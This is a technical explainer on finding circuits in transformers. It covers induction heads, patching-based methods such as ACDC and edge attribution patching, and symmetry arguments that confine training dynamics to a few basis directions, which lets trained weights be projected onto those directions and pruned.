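# Detecting which circuits a transformer has learned by projecting its weights onto coordinates from training dynamics

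## Circuits inside a transformer and how they are usually found

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. Training adjusts its weights, which can number in the billions, and some of them come to form circuits, which are sets of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation. A much-studied example is the induction head, a two-layer circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, give a method for detecting such circuits in a trained network. For a class of pattern-completion tasks they prove, under simplifying assumptions, that weights that start as a combination of a few fixed directions remain a combination of those directions throughout training. Each direction stands for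 an elementary action, such as "attend to the previous position". A two-layer network with one attention head per layer has 28 of these directions, and the induction head needs three. To find the circuit in a trained network, one measures how much of each direction the weights contain and discards everything else in the weights. One then deletes directions one by one, starting with those whose removal raises the network's error least, and stops when the next deletion would push the error over a set limit, which leaves the directions that describe the circuit.

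### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and the models discussed here add a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because all the layers pass information to one another through it and it does no processing of its own. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can write to separate subspaces without interfering with one another.

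Attention heads move information from one position to another. Write hᵢ for the residual stream at position i. A head multiplies hᵢ by a query matrix Q, multiplies the vector hⱼ at each position j by a key matrix K, and takes the dot product of the two results as the score that position i gives to position j:

score(i, j) = (Q hᵢ) · (K hⱼ) = hᵢᵀ (QᵀK) hⱼ

Only the product QᵀK affects the score, so one can treat it as a single object, the key–query matrix. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares A(i, j), which are positive and add up to one over all positions j up to and including i. (Later positions are off limits, since the model has to predict them.) Position i "attends to" position j when A(i, j) is large. That settles where the head takes information from. What it takes, and where it writes it, depends on a value matrix V and a projection matrix P, which again matter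 only as a product. The head adds

Σⱼ A(i, j) · PV hⱼ

to the residual stream at position i, and PV is its output–value map. Elhage and colleagues stress how separable the two halves are. One could record all the attention shares on one run and hold them fixed on the next, and in a network made only of attention layers the output scores would then be a linear function of the input tokens.

After the last transformer layer, an output layer uses the residual stream at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

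Full-size transformers alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each position separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of the networks they analyzed and called this a major weakness of their work. Musat and colleagues also leave them out of their core analysis, arguing that attention layers are mainly responsible for the abilities they study.

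### The induction head on "a b c d a"

Suppose the input is "a b c d a", preceded by a special start token. If the pattern repeats, the next token is b. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the b at position 2 and the a at position 5 begin with no information in common. One attention layer is therefore not enough to connect them.

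The head in layer 1 has a key–query matrix that gives the highest score to the immediately preceding position. Each position therefore attends to its predecessor, and the output–value map copies the predecessor's token into a part of the residual stream that nothing else uses. The result is:

| Position | Own token | Token copied in by layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | start token |
| 2 | b | a |
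| 3 | c | b |
| 4 | d | c |
| 5 | a | d |

In layer 2, the head builds its query from a position's own token and its keys from the copied-in tokens. Position 5 has the query a. Only position 2 has a in the right-hand column, so position 5 attends to position 2 and copies that position's own token, b, into another unused part of the residual stream. The output layer reads that part and raises the logit of b.

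This does not depend on which tokens a and b are. Elhage and colleagues ran their induction heads on a random string of tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary text could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as any head that, on repeated random sequences, attends back to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Olsson and colleagues defined the heads by behaviour because analysing the weights becomes much more complicated in large models with MLPs.

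In a small model, one can see the mechanism directly in the weights. Muşat and colleagues trained a two-layer network with one head per layer on a vocabulary of 32 tokens and 32 positions, then rewrote each weight matrix so that its rows and columns stood for tokens and positions instead of arbitrary dimensions. Each matrix was mostly a single stripe. In layer 1, the stripe ran just below the diagonal of the position-by-position block, which means that each position attends to the previous one. In layer 2, it matched the current token against the token that layer 1 had retrieved, and in the output layer it passed on the token that layer 2 had retrieved. Some noise remained, which they attributed to random initialization and the randomness of training. These three stripes, identified here by eye, are the three directions of the induction head.

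### Finding circuits by hand

Nobody can read GPT-2 that way, so work on a larger network usually starts with its attention patterns, the shares A(i, j) on some sample text. Elhage and colleagues looked at the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel and noticed heads that attended to earlier instances of the token about to come next, such as the pieces of "Dursley". Such a pattern is informative but easy to misread. Seen alone, it makes the second-layer head look as if it has access to the next token in advance, and it doesn't show the first-layer head that shifted the information over by one place.

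Researchers can test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means setting its weights or activations to zero or another neutral value and measuring what the network loses. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads across 34 transformers. In small models, removing the induction heads sharply reduced in-context learning (answering from associations given in the input). For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational. Ablation can also mislead, because zeros, and even averages over a dataset, can put the network into a state that no real input would produce. The damage may then come mostly from the unusual state rather than from the missing component.

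Activation patching avoids most of that. In the procedure described by *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a researcher runs the model on a clean input that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted input that changes it, copies one component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, and measures how much the output changes. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien used this on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model continues with a number above 17. In their corrupted prompts the starting year ended in 01, which gives no reason to favour one two-digit ending over another. They measured the probability the model gave to endings above 17 minus the probability it gave to the rest. Patching led them to late MLPs that boost the larger years and earlier components that respond to the "17".

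### Removing connections one by one

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, observed that several such studies had followed the same routine. The researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, then decide how finely to divide the network, for example into whole heads or single neurons. They then patch repeatedly to remove every connection the behaviour does not need. This last step takes most of the time, and the algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates it.

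ACDC treats the network as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and MLPs. An edge runs from one component to any later component that can read its output, and because of the residual stream that includes components many layers further on. The algorithm begins with the full graph G and a working copy H. It starts at the output and moves backwards through the nodes, and at each node it tries the incoming edges in turn:

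1. Cut the edge provisionally, by feeding the receiving component the value that this edge carries on the corrupted input.
2. Run the network and compute the KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities from the reduced graph have drifted from those of the full network.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.

A larger τ gives a sparser circuit. On the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

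Conmy and colleagues report that the algorithm's results vary a good deal with the threshold, the measure and the choice of corrupted inputs, and that in one experiment the order in which it tried the edges changed the outcome. The algorithm also tends to overlook components that work against the behaviour. For example, the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to pick the right name in a sentence contains some heads that lower the score of the correct answer. A search that removes whatever it can without reducing the score much will usually remove these heads.

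### What came after ACDC

ACDC needs at least one run of the network for every edge, so most of its successors try to search with less computation. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the effect of each patch instead of performing it. For every edge, it multiplies the difference between the corrupted and the clean activation by the gradient of the measure, meaning the rate at which the measure would change if that activation moved slightly. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover all the edges. The estimates are crude, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites an R² of only about 0.27 between them and the true patching effects on a task about Python documentation. EAP nevertheless recovers known circuits better than ACDC, since it only has to put the edges in roughly the right order.

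Later variants improve the estimate. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean input. Relevance patching (RelP, from 2025) replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from layer to layer. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that compares such methods on the same tasks, notes that exact patching becomes intractable as models grow. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) substituted RelP for the gradient in the benchmark's two best attribution methods and found that this worked well on Llama 3.1, which is far larger than GPT-2 Small.

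Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) attaches a trainable value to every edge, trains these values together to keep the behaviour with as few edges as possible, and then rounds each value to on or off. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Edge Pruning's circuits in GPT-2 have less than half the edges of those from ACDC or EAP at equal quality, and the method scales to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. It needs extra memory and changes to the network's code, according to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), which also criticizes EAP for missing interactions between components. By mid-2026 there were enough of these algorithms for *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, to compare libraries against a list of 13.

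Most of these methods still need matched pairs of clean and corrupted inputs, which are easy to write for a fill-in-the-blank sentence but, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) observes, substantially harder to write for natural text or behaviour in several steps. The standard test of a circuit, faithfulness, can also mislead. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits produced by the same algorithm and found that the faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 20.6% of pairs for ACDC, 15.9% for EAP and 24.4% for EAP-IG.

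### A large search space and an answer in heads

Musat and colleagues motivate their method with two shortcomings of this approach. One is the size of the search. A graph with 32,000 edges has 2 to the power of 32,000 subgraphs, and any algorithm can examine only a tiny fraction of them. ACDC follows a single greedy path, and EAP scores each edge as if the others did not change. Dividing the network more finely gives a more detailed answer but increases the number of edges. Musat and colleagues' method uses only 28 directions for a two-layer network, but this list is available only for tasks that the proof covers.

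The other shortcoming is that these methods don't give a formula for what a head's key–query matrix compares. Most circuit work identifies attention heads. Some newer work identifies single neurons, or traces circuits through a replacement model, a more readable stand-in for parts of the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the replacement-model approach as a separate branch of circuit discovery in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Conmy and colleagues leave the researcher to form and test a hypothesis about each surviving component.

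For example, a head-level search for the induction head in the two-layer network can show at best that head 1 feeds head 2 and head 2 feeds the output. Musat and colleagues count 16 different elementary actions that the key–query matrix in layer 2 can contain, and many of them give the same search result. If the graph separates a head's query input from its key input, as ACDC allows, the search also shows that the queries come from the original embeddings and the keys from head 1. That still leaves four possible actions. Head 2 is an induction head only if it matches the current token to the same token. It could instead match the current token to one that training has taught it to associate with that token, or match the current position to the same position or the one before.

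## Why training keeps the weights in a few directions

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly computing the gradient of the loss (the network's error) and moving the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The gradient is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest. A network with a million weights has a million-dimensional weight space, but on the tasks that the proofs cover, the weights keep to a few fixed directions because the gradient is a combination of the same directions as the weights. The combinations of these directions form an invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that training never leaves if it starts there.

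The proofs concern the population gradient, the gradient averaged over every input the task can produce. Real training estimates this average from a small batch of inputs at each step, which introduces sampling noise that the proofs don't cover.

### The argument from symmetry

An induction head's task is to continue "a b c a" with b and, when the tokens are renamed, "p q r p" with q. If every string appears in the training data as often as each of its renamed versions, renaming the tokens throughout the data only changes the order of the examples.

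Inside the network each token is a vector. If these vectors all have the same length and are at right angles to one another, the renaming multiplies each one by an orthogonal matrix E. (An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, so EᵀE = EEᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix.) An attention head with key–query matrix W gives two token vectors x and y the score xᵀWy.

1. Suppose that W is so far a multiple of the identity, W = cI. The renamed vectors Ex and Ey get the score (Ex)ᵀ(cI)(Ey) = c xᵀEᵀEy = c xᵀy, which is the score that x and y had before. The head therefore attends to the same places, and the network makes the same predictions under new names, with the same loss.
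2. On a single input, the gradient for W is a sum of terms g · xyᵀ, where g is the rate at which the loss changes with that score. Renaming leaves g alone and turns xyᵀ into E(xyᵀ)Eᵀ, so the whole gradient picks up an E on the left and an Eᵀ on the right.
3. Average over all inputs. Since renaming only reorders the data, the population gradient G must be the same before and after. Hence G = EGEᵀ.
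4. This equation holds for every renaming that preserves the data, and few matrices satisfy so many equations at once. If the ones that do are exactly the matrices allowed for W in step 1, then the updated W is again one of them, and the argument can start over.

This kind of reasoning was applied to two-layer networks before it was applied to attention. *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks* (2022) proves that if an orthogonal transformation leaves both the data and the target function unchanged, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) preserves that symmetry when the network is very wide.

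Some invariant manifolds don't depend on the data. If two neurons in the same layer start with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same gradients and stay identical on any task. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) derives manifolds of this type from symmetries of the architecture: reordering the neurons of a layer, or in some networks flipping their signs, doesn't change the output. Since these manifolds exist whatever the network is learning, we can't use them to list the actions that a particular task calls for, and need the task's symmetries instead.

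### The smallest case

Suppose first that the data are as symmetric as possible, so that G = EGEᵀ for every orthogonal matrix E. Then G is a multiple of the identity. Muşat and colleagues prove this using only two kinds of E, and the 2 × 2 case illustrates the proof.

Let G have the rows (p, q) and (r, s), and let E flip the sign of the second coordinate. Then EGEᵀ has the rows (p, −q) and (−r, s). If this equals G, then q = −q and r = −r, so q and r are both zero. Now let E swap the two coordinates instead. This exchanges p and s on the diagonal, so if EGEᵀ again equals G, then p = s and G is p times the identity.

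The same argument from sign flips and swaps works for a matrix of any size. Flipping the sign of coordinate j changes the sign of every entry in row j and column j except the diagonal one, where the two changes cancel. By symmetry, the flip must also leave the population gradient unchanged, so the entries that change sign must be zero. Repeating this for every coordinate leaves only the diagonal, and swapping coordinates shows that the diagonal entries are equal. The population gradient of a 16 × 16 matrix is therefore determined by one number instead of 256 independent entries.

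This result has two variants. In the first, G connects two kinds of vector, such as tokens and positions, and the data allow separate rotations E and F of the two kinds. The condition becomes G = EGFᵀ. Choosing E = I and F = −I gives G = −G, so G is zero. In the second, the data have less symmetry, so the original condition holds only for rotations that respect some fixed relation between vectors. Suppose the relation is a matrix M that swaps the first and second halves of a vector's coordinates. With fewer rotations constraining G, it can include a multiple of M as well as a multiple of the identity, and the solutions are exactly the matrices c₁I + c₂M.

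### The theorem for the induction head

Muşat and colleagues used these facts in 2025 on a minimal version of the induction-head task. An input consists of N pairs, each an item followed by its label, and then one of the items again as a query. The network has to output that item's label:

a₁ b₁ a₂ b₂ a₃ b₃ a₂ → b₂

The items and labels are vectors with D coordinates, drawn at random for every input rather than taken from a vocabulary, so the network has nothing to memorize. Each pair also has a random position vector p. The item carries p and the label carries Mp, with the M just described. M lets the network find the item that belongs to a label, and stands in for "the previous position". The query carries no position vector.

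The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. Each head has a single key–query matrix in place of separate query and key matrices, and it has no output–value map. Each layer appends its result to the residual stream instead of adding it, so the vector at every position doubles in length and nothing is overwritten. Muşat and colleagues argue that this is equivalent to a residual stream with very many dimensions, where vectors from different layers would be almost at right angles.

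The theorem assumes that all weights start at zero, that every training step uses the population gradient, and that the data are isotropic. Isotropic means that rotating all items and labels together, or all position vectors together, leaves the distribution unchanged. Vectors with independent Gaussian coordinates satisfy this condition. Under these assumptions, 19 coefficients describe the weights completely at every step of training.

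| Matrix | Size | Weights | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 key–query | 2D × 2D | 4D² | 3 |
| Layer 2 key–query | 4D × 4D | 16D² | 12 |
| Output | 8D × D | 8D² | 4 |
| Total | | 28D² | 19 |

In layer 1, the part of the matrix that compares tokens with tokens is a multiple of I (one coefficient), the part that compares positions with positions has the form c₁I + c₂M (two coefficients), and the parts that would compare tokens with positions are zero. In layer 2, the query and the key can each use either what a position started with or what layer 1 brought in, which gives four combinations with three coefficients each. The output layer can draw on four token vectors, each through a multiple of I.

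The number 19 does not depend on the size of the network. With D = 16 there are 7,168 weights, and with D = 256 there are about 1.8 million. (The 28 in 28D² counts blocks of size D × D. That the 2026 paper arrives at 28 directions for a two-layer network is a coincidence.)

The proof goes through the network once forwards and once backwards. We rotate all items and labels by E and all position vectors by F, where F respects M, so that each label's position is still the swapped version of its item's. If the weights have the structure in the theorem, every score in layer 1 is a sum of terms such as xᵀy, pᵀp′ and pᵀMp′, which the rotations don't change. The attention shares therefore stay the same, and layer 1 retrieves the same mixture, rotated. The scores in layer 2 don't change either, for the same reason. The network's output and the correct label are both rotated by E, so the squared distance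 between them, which is the loss, is unchanged.

In the backward pass, the gradient of each block is multiplied by a rotation on each side. Both rotations are E if the block compares tokens and F if it compares positions, and there is one of each if it mixes them. The population gradient must equal its rotated version, so by the results above, its token blocks have the form cI, its position blocks have the form c₁I + c₂M, and its mixed blocks are zero. The weights already had this structure, so a gradient step preserves it. Training starts from all-zero weights, which have the structure with all 19 coefficients at zero, so the weights keep it after every step.

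The network can learn even when its weights start at zero. At first both heads attend equally to everything and retrieve an average of the context. That average contains a little of the correct label, so passing it on gives a lower loss than outputting nothing, and the output layer begins to learn. Attending to the right place in layer 2 then lowers the loss further, so layer 2 begins to learn too, and layer 1 follows. Because the weights stay in a few directions, it is possible to calculate how long this takes. Muşat and colleagues kept only the three coefficients that make up an induction head and also assumed, among other things, that all inputs are orthonormal and that the query always repeats the last item. This reduces the loss to an explicit formula in three variables. They used it to prove that the output coefficient reaches one half after a time proportional to N, and the coefficients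 of layer 2 and then layer 1 do so after times proportional to N².

They also trained the network by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with batches of 512 inputs instead of the full population. Plots of the resulting weight matrices show the predicted pattern of diagonals and empty blocks.

### Block-list tasks

The 2025 theorem covers one task, in which there is nothing to memorize. Musat and colleagues extended it in 2026 to a class that they call block-list tasks. The input is a list of blocks with at most k tokens each, the last block is incomplete, and the network has to predict its next token. Two examples:

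- **Associative recall.** Each block is a pair, and the network completes the last pair from an earlier occurrence: [a b] [c d] [e f] [c] → d. This is the induction-head task again.
- **Two-hop induction.** The network has to chain two look-ups: [b c] [e f] [a b] [a] → c. The query a leads to b, and b leads to c.

The class also includes tasks that require matching a longer prefix. Musat and colleagues include the name-picking task from research on GPT-2 Small in this class.

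Tokens now have fixed embeddings, so the network can also learn facts about them. The vocabulary contains common tokens, which come in permanent pairs, and rare tokens, which have no partner. Musat and colleagues give the example of "Alan", which is often followed by "Turing" in computer science books, but sometimes by "Baker". A network could predict the word after "Alan" from the usual pairing (in-weights learning) or from what followed "Alan" earlier in the same text (in-context learning).

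Permanent pairs reduce the symmetry, because exchanging "Turing" with an arbitrary word would break a pair and so change the data. The renamings that leave the data unchanged keep partners together, either by exchanging one whole pair with another or by exchanging the two members of a pair. With 16 common tokens in eight pairs, about 10 million of the roughly 21 trillion possible renamings do this.

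The second symmetry concerns position. In real text, any number of irrelevant words may separate two relevant phrases. The task imitates this by giving each block a random positional offset, as if the blocks were scattered through a much longer document. Shifting all the blocks by the same amount then leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. The network encodes positions with sines and cosines at several frequencies, like clock hands turning at different speeds. A shift in position turns each hand, and here M is the matrix that turns every hand back by one position.

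### The assumptions and the theorem

The 2026 theorem rests on six assumptions, three about the data and three about the network:

1. Common tokens have no relations to one another except their pairings, and all the pairs are interchangeable.
2. Every block has an independent, uniformly random positional offset.
3. Rare tokens get new random embeddings for every sequence, with the same mean and spread as those of the common tokens, so the network cannot memorize anything about them.
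4. Token and position embeddings stand at right angles to one another, all common tokens have embeddings of equal length, and these embeddings add up to zero.
5. Each head's key–query matrix is a single trainable matrix, not a product of two.
6. The output–value maps do not change during training, and each head writes into its own part of the residual stream, at right angles to everything else.

According to Musat and colleagues, the last one is the main simplification. It plays the same role as appending each layer's output did in 2025, but with one head per layer, each additional layer doubles the width that the residual stream needs. Their two-layer networks are 128 dimensions wide, and their five-layer network is 1,024.

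The gradient confinement theorem uses a fixed set of matrices for each layer, called basis directions, each of which represents one of the elementary actions. If every key–query matrix and the output matrix are combinations of their basis directions, then so is the population gradient. The weights can start at any such combination, whereas the 2025 theorem required them to start at zero.

The weights therefore stay in this set throughout training. Each step of gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights. Both are combinations of the basis directions, so the result is too.

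The proof uses the same argument as the 2025 one. A permitted renaming combined with a positional shift leaves every attention score unchanged, so the residual stream and the output undergo the matching rotation. The loss is now the usual one for language models, based on the probability of the correct token, and it does not change because renaming permutes the probabilities along with the correct token. The population gradient G must therefore satisfy G = EGEᵀ for every permitted rotation E, and the remaining step is to find the matrices that do.

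### What the renamings leave

Take the part of G that compares tokens with tokens, and write G(s, t) for its entry for query token s and key token t. The symmetry condition is that G(s, t) does not change when a permitted renaming acts on s and t together. Two pairs, a with a′ and b with b′, are enough to see the pattern:

| | a | a′ | b | b′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | x | y | z | z |
| **a′** | y | x | z | z |
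| **b** | z | z | x | y |
| **b′** | z | z | y | x |

Exchanging a with a′ moves the entry (a, a) to (a′, a′), and exchanging the two pairs moves it to (b, b), so all the diagonal entries equal some number x. The entry (a, a′) can move to (a′, a), (b, b′) and (b′, b), so these all equal some y. The remaining entries are for unrelated tokens, meaning two tokens that are neither identical nor partners. A renaming can move any of these entries to any other, so they all equal some z. No permitted renaming turns a token and its partner into two unrelated tokens, so x, y and z may differ.

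The matrix is thus a sum of three parts,

G = (x − z) I + (y − z) C + z J,

where I is the identity, C is the partner map, which takes each token to its partner, and J has a 1 in every entry. A head can learn to look for the same token or for its partner, and J only adds a constant that is the same for any two common tokens. In terms of the embeddings, J is the sum of all the embedding vectors multiplied by its own transpose, so it vanishes if they add up to zero. That is the purpose of the last part of assumption 4. Without it, as Musat and colleagues note, J survives and the manifold is only approximately invariant. (Strictly, it always is, because non-zero vectors at right angles to one another cannot add up to zero.)

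The blocks of G that mix tokens with positions are zero. Turning every clock hand by half a circle changes the sign of each position vector and leaves the tokens the same, so each mixed block must equal its own negative.

Symmetry determines most, but not all, of the form of the part that compares positions with positions. Since the data permit turning each hand independently by any angle, G can only turn and rescale each hand, without mixing it with the others. The turn can still differ for each frequency's hand. Musat and colleagues use further properties of sine and cosine embeddings to tie the frequencies together, and get combinations of I, M, M² and so on up to Mᵏ⁻¹, which stand for the same position, one position back, two positions back and so on up to k − 1 positions back. For tasks built from pairs, only I and M remain.

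The same calculation works for other relations between tokens. If the pairs have a direction, as with countries and their capitals, the two members of a pair are not interchangeable. After similar centring, five matrices remain instead of two: separate identities for first members, second members and unrelated tokens, and a separate map for each direction. In general, before any centring, there is one matrix for each class of token pairs, where two pairs belong to the same class if a permitted renaming turns one into the other. If every word had a unique set of relations to the others, no renamings would be permitted. Each entry of the matrix would then form its own class, so the argument would not rule out any matrix.

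Musat and colleagues also consider networks closer to a standard transformer. For output–value maps that change during training, they offer a sketch that they say is not a proof. For MLPs they claim a full extension, but one step looks doubtful. It requires that rotating a vector and then applying the MLP's non-linear function to each coordinate give the same result as applying the function first and then rotating. This is true when the rotation only permutes coordinates, as renamings do in a suitable basis, but it is not true in general when the rotation turns a clock hand by an arbitrary angle.

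### Staying on the manifold and moving towards it

The corollary applies to weights that start on the manifold, but networks normally start from random weights, which are almost entirely off it. The two-layer network of width 128 has 49,152 trainable weights and 28 basis directions, so a random starting point has on average about 0.06% of its squared length in those directions. Explaining why a trained network should be close to the manifold requires a stronger property, attraction, which means that training from elsewhere moves the weights towards it. Musat and colleagues state that they prove invariance but show attraction only empirically.

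A line can be invariant under gradient descent, meaning that weights that start on it stay on it, without attracting nearby weights. For example, the loss (u − 1)² − v² + v⁴ is the same for v and −v. If v starts at exactly zero, its gradient is zero and it stays there, so the line v = 0 is invariant. But if v starts at 0.01, gradient descent increases it until it settles near 0.71.

Whether a manifold attracts nearby weights depends on how the loss curves across it. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) analyzes mirror symmetries, such as the one between v and −v. On the manifold of points that the mirror leaves in place, the gradient has no component leading away from the manifold, and the matrix of second derivatives does not mix directions along it with directions across it. A small deviation from the manifold therefore evolves, at first, independently of movement along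 it. The deviation shrinks where the loss curves upwards across the manifold, grows where it curves downwards, and stays the same where the loss is flat. The symmetry determines where the manifold lies, but neither the symmetry nor the confinement theorem determines the sign of this curvature.

The symmetry of random starting weights is a property of the distribution they are drawn from. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) proves, by induction over training steps, that if we rotate both the data and the starting weights, gradient descent produces correspondingly rotated weights at every later step. When the data and the distribution of starting weights are both symmetric, the distribution of trained weights is therefore symmetric too. The average over many training runs would then have the symmetric structure, but any single run could still be far from it. In an infinitely wide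 network, a single run has this structure too, because the network already contains every possible random neuron in the right proportion.

For finite networks, *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) compares the real network with a symmetrized copy, built by averaging over all the task's symmetries. The error then splits into the symmetric copy's error and the real network's distance from that copy. The result covers two-layer networks on a different kind of task, but a proof of attraction for transformers would need a comparable way to track the asymmetric part.

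The direct evidence for attraction comes from an experiment by Musat and colleagues. They trained the two-layer network for 250 steps and found that its weights became increasingly aligned with the manifold. They used a single random seed and built assumptions 4 to 6 into the network. Alignment can also rise without attraction. If the coefficients of a few basis directions grow while the off-manifold remainder (the part of the weights that no basis direction accounts for) stays the same size, the remainder becomes a smaller share of the total.

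The corollary applies only to plain gradient descent. Adam and its variant AdamW, which are standard for language models, rescale the step for each weight according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. After rescaling, a step that was a combination of the basis directions generally no longer is one. Musat and colleagues used AdamW to train the five-layer network on which they demonstrated circuit detection, so the corollary would not guarantee that its weights stay on the manifold even if they started there.

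## From trained weights to a circuit: projection and pruning

The confinement theorem gives a list of directions. To find which of them a particular network has learned, Musat and colleagues project its trained weights onto those directions and then prune.

### Writing down the directions

The list depends only on the task and the number of layers and heads, so one can write it down before looking at any weights. A direction in a key–query matrix combines three choices: what the attending position reads from its own residual stream (the query side), what it reads from the other positions (the key side), and the relation used to match the two. Tasks built from pairs have four relations: same token, partner token, same position, and one position back.

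In layer 1, a head can only read the original embeddings, so there are four directions. In layer 2, each side can also read what layer 1 copied in, which gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 directions. Every further layer doubles the options on each side, because information can reach it through any combination of earlier heads. A five-layer network with one head per layer has 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 directions in its attention layers. The output matrix has another 64, for a total of 1,428.

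Each direction is an explicit matrix. V₁ is the complete output–value map of the head in layer 1, and its pseudo-inverse, V₁⁺, recovers the original vector from the head's output. The induction head's direction in layer 2 is I V₁⁺, where I acts only on token vectors. This direction matches a position's own token against the tokens that layer 1 copied in.

### Measuring the coefficients

Given a trained matrix W and basis directions B₁, …, Bₙ, we want the coefficients c₁, …, cₙ that bring c₁B₁ + … + cₙBₙ as close as possible to W, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared differences between entries. The tool for this is the Frobenius inner product ⟨A, B⟩ = tr(AᵀB), which multiplies each entry of A by the corresponding entry of B and adds up the results. If the basis directions are orthogonal to one another, meaning that ⟨Bᵢ, Bⱼ⟩ = 0 for every two of them, each coefficient has its own formula:

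cᵢ = ⟨Bᵢ, W⟩ / ⟨Bᵢ, Bᵢ⟩

Musat and colleagues name the projection step in their algorithm but give no formula for it. The formula here is the standard projection under the Frobenius inner product, which they use elsewhere in the paper.

Take a vocabulary of four tokens in two pairs, in the order a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, and suppose that training has produced this table of scores, with the attending token on the left and the token it looks at along the top:

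| | a₁ | b₁ | a₂ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **b₁** | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **a₂** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| **b₂** | 0.1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The identity I has ones on the diagonal, so ⟨I, W⟩ = 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. Dividing by ⟨I, I⟩ = 4 gives a coefficient of 0.1. The partner map C has ones where a token meets its partner, so ⟨C, W⟩ = 1.9 + 2.1 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 8, and its coefficient is 2.0. This head attends to the current token's partner and hardly at all to the token itself.

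Subtracting 0.1 I + 2.0 C from W leaves eight entries of 0.1 or −0.1 and eight zeros. The squares of these entries add up to 0.08, compared with 16.12 for W, so the off-manifold remainder is about 0.5% of W's squared norm.

The simple formula fails when directions overlap. Suppose that we add the matrix J, which has a one in every entry, because the token embeddings do not add up to zero. J overlaps with both I and C, and the formula would give it a coefficient of 8.8/16 = 0.55, although the entries for unrelated tokens average only 0.05. The correct method is least squares, which solves for all the coefficients together:

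G c = b, with Gᵢⱼ = ⟨Bᵢ, Bⱼ⟩ and bᵢ = ⟨Bᵢ, W⟩

G is called the Gram matrix. In the example it gives 0.05 for I, 1.95 for C and 0.05 for J.

### Directions that coincide

Least squares has a unique solution only if no direction is a combination of the others, and the position directions can violate this condition. In the clock-hand encoding of positions, M turns each hand by its own frequency. In tasks built from pairs, Musat and colleagues restrict the frequencies to multiples of π, so a hand turns by half a circle or a whole number of circles from one position to the next.

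If every frequency is π, then M = −I on position vectors, so "attend to the previous position" and "avoid your own position" describe the same matrix. For example, 3M, −3I and M − 2I are all equal, and there is no way to choose between these descriptions from the weights. Only the difference between the coefficients of M and I is determined. The 28 directions of the two-layer network would span 23 dimensions, and the 1,428 directions of the five-layer network would span 1,087.

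Software usually returns coefficients even when the Gram matrix is singular. A solver that keeps coefficients small would split 3M into 1.5M − 1.5I, and pruning could then delete one term, leaving half the original action attributed to only M or only I. One should therefore check that the Gram matrix is invertible before interpreting any coefficient. Including at least one frequency that is a multiple of 2π removes the problem, because that hand stays in place while the others reverse. I and M are then independent, though not necessarily orthogonal.

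### How much of the weights to expect by chance

Any matrix has some component along any set of directions, so the size of a projection should be compared with a baseline. If the weights are random with no preferred direction, each dimension has the same expected share of the squared norm. In the example above, two directions out of 16 dimensions would be expected to hold 12.5% of the squared norm by chance, compared with the 99.5% found.

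For the two-layer network the baseline is about 0.06%, and random weights would exceed 0.1% less than 1% of the time. For the five-layer network, whose five key–query matrices and output matrix have about 6.3 million entries, it is about 0.02%. Shares far above these levels show that training has favoured the basis directions. The remainder could still matter, since a mechanism that the network relies on might account for only a few per cent of the squared norm.

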